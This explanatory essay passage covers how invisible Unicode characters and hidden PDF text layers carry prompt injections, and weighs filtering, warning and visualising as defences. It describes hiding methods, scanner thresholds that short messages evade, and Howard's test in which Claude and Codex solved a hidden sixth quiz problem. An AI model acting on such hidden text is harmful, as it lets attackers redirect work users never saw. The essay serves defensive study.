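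If the analyst wants the model's help, the application can write out the hidden characters' code points, though each tag character then becomes nine visible ones, as in `<U+E0048>`. Decoding the message into ordinary letters makes it easier to read but turns it into an ordinary prompt injection, so the application should at least label the decoded text as evidence.

### Hidden text in assignments

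A filter would also disable SteganoPrompt, the tool in *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* that adds an invisible request for a code phrase to a teacher's assignment. The idea grew out of a course at George Washington University, where the instructor announced a word of the day at each quiz and students wrote it on their papers to show they were in the room. That check doesn't work for homework, and even in class a student can text the word to a friend.

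The researchers found that 256 bytes of hidden text stayed intact when copied through Microsoft Word, Google Docs, PDF, Gmail, Outlook, Slack and three common learning platforms. Posts on X and some versions of Apple Notes did not preserve it. An attacker's hidden text would presumably survive in the same products, so a company can't count on its office software to remove it.

The tool already fails with some models. In tests up to July 2026, six of thirteen model configurations never produced the phrase, including Llama 3, Llama 4 and the latest GPT-5 models. A student can also remove the hidden text with one line of code, or ask a chatbot to restate the assignment and paste the result into a new conversation. The second method worked in all 18 trials. The researchers did not test the tool on students, so nobody knows how many copied answers it would catch or how often honest students would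 be suspected.

They ask teachers to announce the policy in advance and to treat a match as a reason to talk to the student, not as proof. They also argue that the announcement deters more copying than the tool detects. If so, teachers would keep much of the benefit without the hidden characters. A filter can't delete an attacker's message and keep a teacher's, because both are instructions that the person pasting the text doesn't know about. Losing the teacher's message seems a small problem compared with misspelling Persian.

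### How often a filter would touch ordinary text

GitHub's 2021 scan for unclosed direction controls raised very few alarms for more than a billion commits, and almost all of them were false. The two facts are compatible because the percentages have different denominators:

| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How many alarms were false? | 7,355 of 7,444 alarms | 98.8% |
| How many commits caused a false alarm? | 7,355 of 1 billion commits | 0.0007% |

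(This assumes the 98.8% refers to commits, not files.) Accidents were rare, but suspicious uses were much rarer, so accidents made up most of the alarms. Boucher and Anderson warn that their result does not mean a check would often trouble programmers. At the average rate, a project with 10,000 commits a year would get about one false alarm every 14 years.

Projects vary widely around this average. The non-malicious hits included controls at the start of file paths, faulty strings in right-to-left languages and controls in translated message templates. A program translated into Hebrew or Arabic would therefore probably trigger far more alarms than one only in English. The scan also skipped markup, including web pages, and did not count joiners or variation selectors, which are common in Persian text and in chats full of emoji.

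The share of false alarms can also change suddenly while the rule stays the same. Before the loan-themed phishing campaign, Microsoft's search for tag characters in email matched mostly harmless messages, even with the three flags excluded. The campaign then accounted for about 96% of matches, so most alarms were correct. Microsoft doesn't give the total number of emails it searched, so the share that matched is unknown.

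Most hits in the skill collections were ordinary emoji, but Rehberger published no counts. Rehberger's scanner gives a high rating to more than ten tag characters in a row, or to more than 100 scattered ones. The England flag emoji contains a run of six, and each flag starts with a black flag character that interrupts the run, so a few flags in a row don't get a high rating, but neither does a hidden message of ten letters or fewer.

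### Alternatives to deletion

A false alarm does little harm if the filter deletes a character that had no effect. It does much more if the application rejects the whole text, because one stray byte order mark can then block a long document. Rejection makes sense for short fields that should never contain invisible characters, such as account numbers, and when the sender can correct the text and resubmit it.

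A warning leaves the text intact but works only if someone reads it. GitHub's banner can help a reviewer, but when an agent processes a mailbox overnight, no one is there to see a warning. The agent could hold a flagged message until morning, though every false alarm would then delay a harmless message.

Making the characters visible preserves the most information. Leroy and Davis want editors to draw a thin vertical bar for a non-joiner and a small arrow for a direction mark, while keeping each character's effect on the text. If an editor replaced the controls in the Arabic sentence with symbols, the display would again show Google as a subsidiary of YouTube. A prompt can't overlay symbols. Writing out the code point replaces the character and splits a Persian word in two, so writing out code points suits tag characters and files under investigation better than everyday Persian.

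It's also possible to allow a joiner or non-joiner only where the script needs one. The Unicode Consortium's rules, which it wrote for names such as usernames, come down to this:

- A non-joiner may separate two letters that would otherwise connect, as in *be-ruz*.
- In Indic scripts, a non-joiner may stand between two letters after the sign that removes a consonant's vowel.
- A joiner may follow that sign, unless a vowel sign comes next.

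These rules would delete the entire binary messages in Reverse CAPTCHA, because Graves put the zero-width spaces and non-joiners between the first two words of an English question, where no letters connect. Graves warns that deleting every zero-width character would damage Indic text and emoji, and recommends looking for the patterns that known encodings use. Rules based on the script seem safer, because an attacker can avoid known patterns by inventing a new encoding but can't change where Persian needs a non-joiner.

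The rules still let a writer hide text by including or omitting a non-joiner at each permitted position. Each position stores only one bit, so the twelve characters of "Reply VIOLET", at eight bits each, would need 96 positions. In Persian, the result would normally look misspelled, but Pournader (2008) noted on a mailing list that some fonts made only for Arabic don't show the difference after certain letters. The gap is bigger in Tamil, which needs one of these characters in only a single case, so in most permitted positions they have no visible effect. The Consortium suggests stricter rules for developers who know the script.

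In older guidance, the Unicode Consortium recommends allowing joiners, U+FE0F and tag characters in emoji only within the sequences it has defined. It expects these checks to take little time, because the characters are rare in names and the software can skip everything else.

For an ordinary prompt, these defaults would avoid most of the damage:

| Family | Default treatment | Exception |
|---|---|---|
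| Tag characters | Delete and log | Flags of England, Scotland and Wales |
| Overrides | Delete and log | Part numbers that mix Hebrew and English letters |
| Other direction controls | Delete | Marks and closed pairs in Arabic or Hebrew text |
| Joiner and non-joiner | Delete | Positions where the script or a defined emoji needs one |
| Zero-width space | Delete | Thai and Khmer text that a person will read |
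| Word joiner and U+FEFF | Delete | Files that the application has to save unchanged |
| Variation selectors | Delete | A single selector in a combination the Consortium lists |

Direction controls can reorder the text between them even when each opening control has a matching close, so an approval screen should show any that remain as visible symbols. Agents that edit files and analysts who study suspicious text need every family of hidden characters written out as code points.

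### Instructions in ordinary letters

None of these treatments affects an instruction in ordinary letters. An attacker can write one openly in a long web page and rely on the user not to read it, or hide it with formatting, as in the fake Booking.com invoice. The fraudsters who formatted their tag characters as tiny white text could switch to ordinary letters and keep the formatting.

A check for white text has to run before text extraction. Extraction usually discards colour and size, so white text can no longer be told apart from black text.

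PDF files offer another hiding place, because the text that software extracts can differ from what the page shows. Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, tested this with an algebra quiz. The printed page had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical, but its extractable text contained a sixth problem:

```
t² − 11t + 24 = 0
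```

It also contained stranger additions, including a request for any AI solver to name its provider and version, a request for a cryptographic signature, and text from the film *The Shining*. Two of the printed questions were in the opposite order in the hidden layer.

Howard gave each version of the quiz to Claude and to OpenAI's coding agent Codex in a new session, with a neutral request for a complete answer sheet. Both added a sixth problem only when given the altered quiz, and they solved it correctly (t is 3 or 8). They ignored the request for a signature and the film quotation, did not visibly name their model, and answered the printed questions in the printed order.

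Both assistants noticed the discrepancy. Claude wrote that the extra problem was not on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated embedded notes to AI systems as content, not as instructions, but it still solved the problem. Howard is concerned that the hidden text changed what the assistants thought the assignment was. It's debatable whether they did anything wrong, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both disclosed the extra problem. There was only one run for each assistant and version, so the experiment doesn't show how often this happens.

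The same mechanism could cause financial harm. An assistant that refuses hidden instructions might still count a hidden line in an invoice's total, because the line looks like data. A filter for invisible characters would find nothing to delete, since the hidden text consists of ordinary letters, digits and symbols.

An application can defend against this by comparing the extracted text with what optical character recognition reads from an image of each page. This comparison would have exposed Howard's sixth problem, and it should also expose white text. It takes more computing than a character filter, and recognition errors will cause some false alarms. It also can't detect a malicious line that is visible on the page. If someone had printed the sixth problem visibly, the two texts would have matched, whether or not the teacher had written it.
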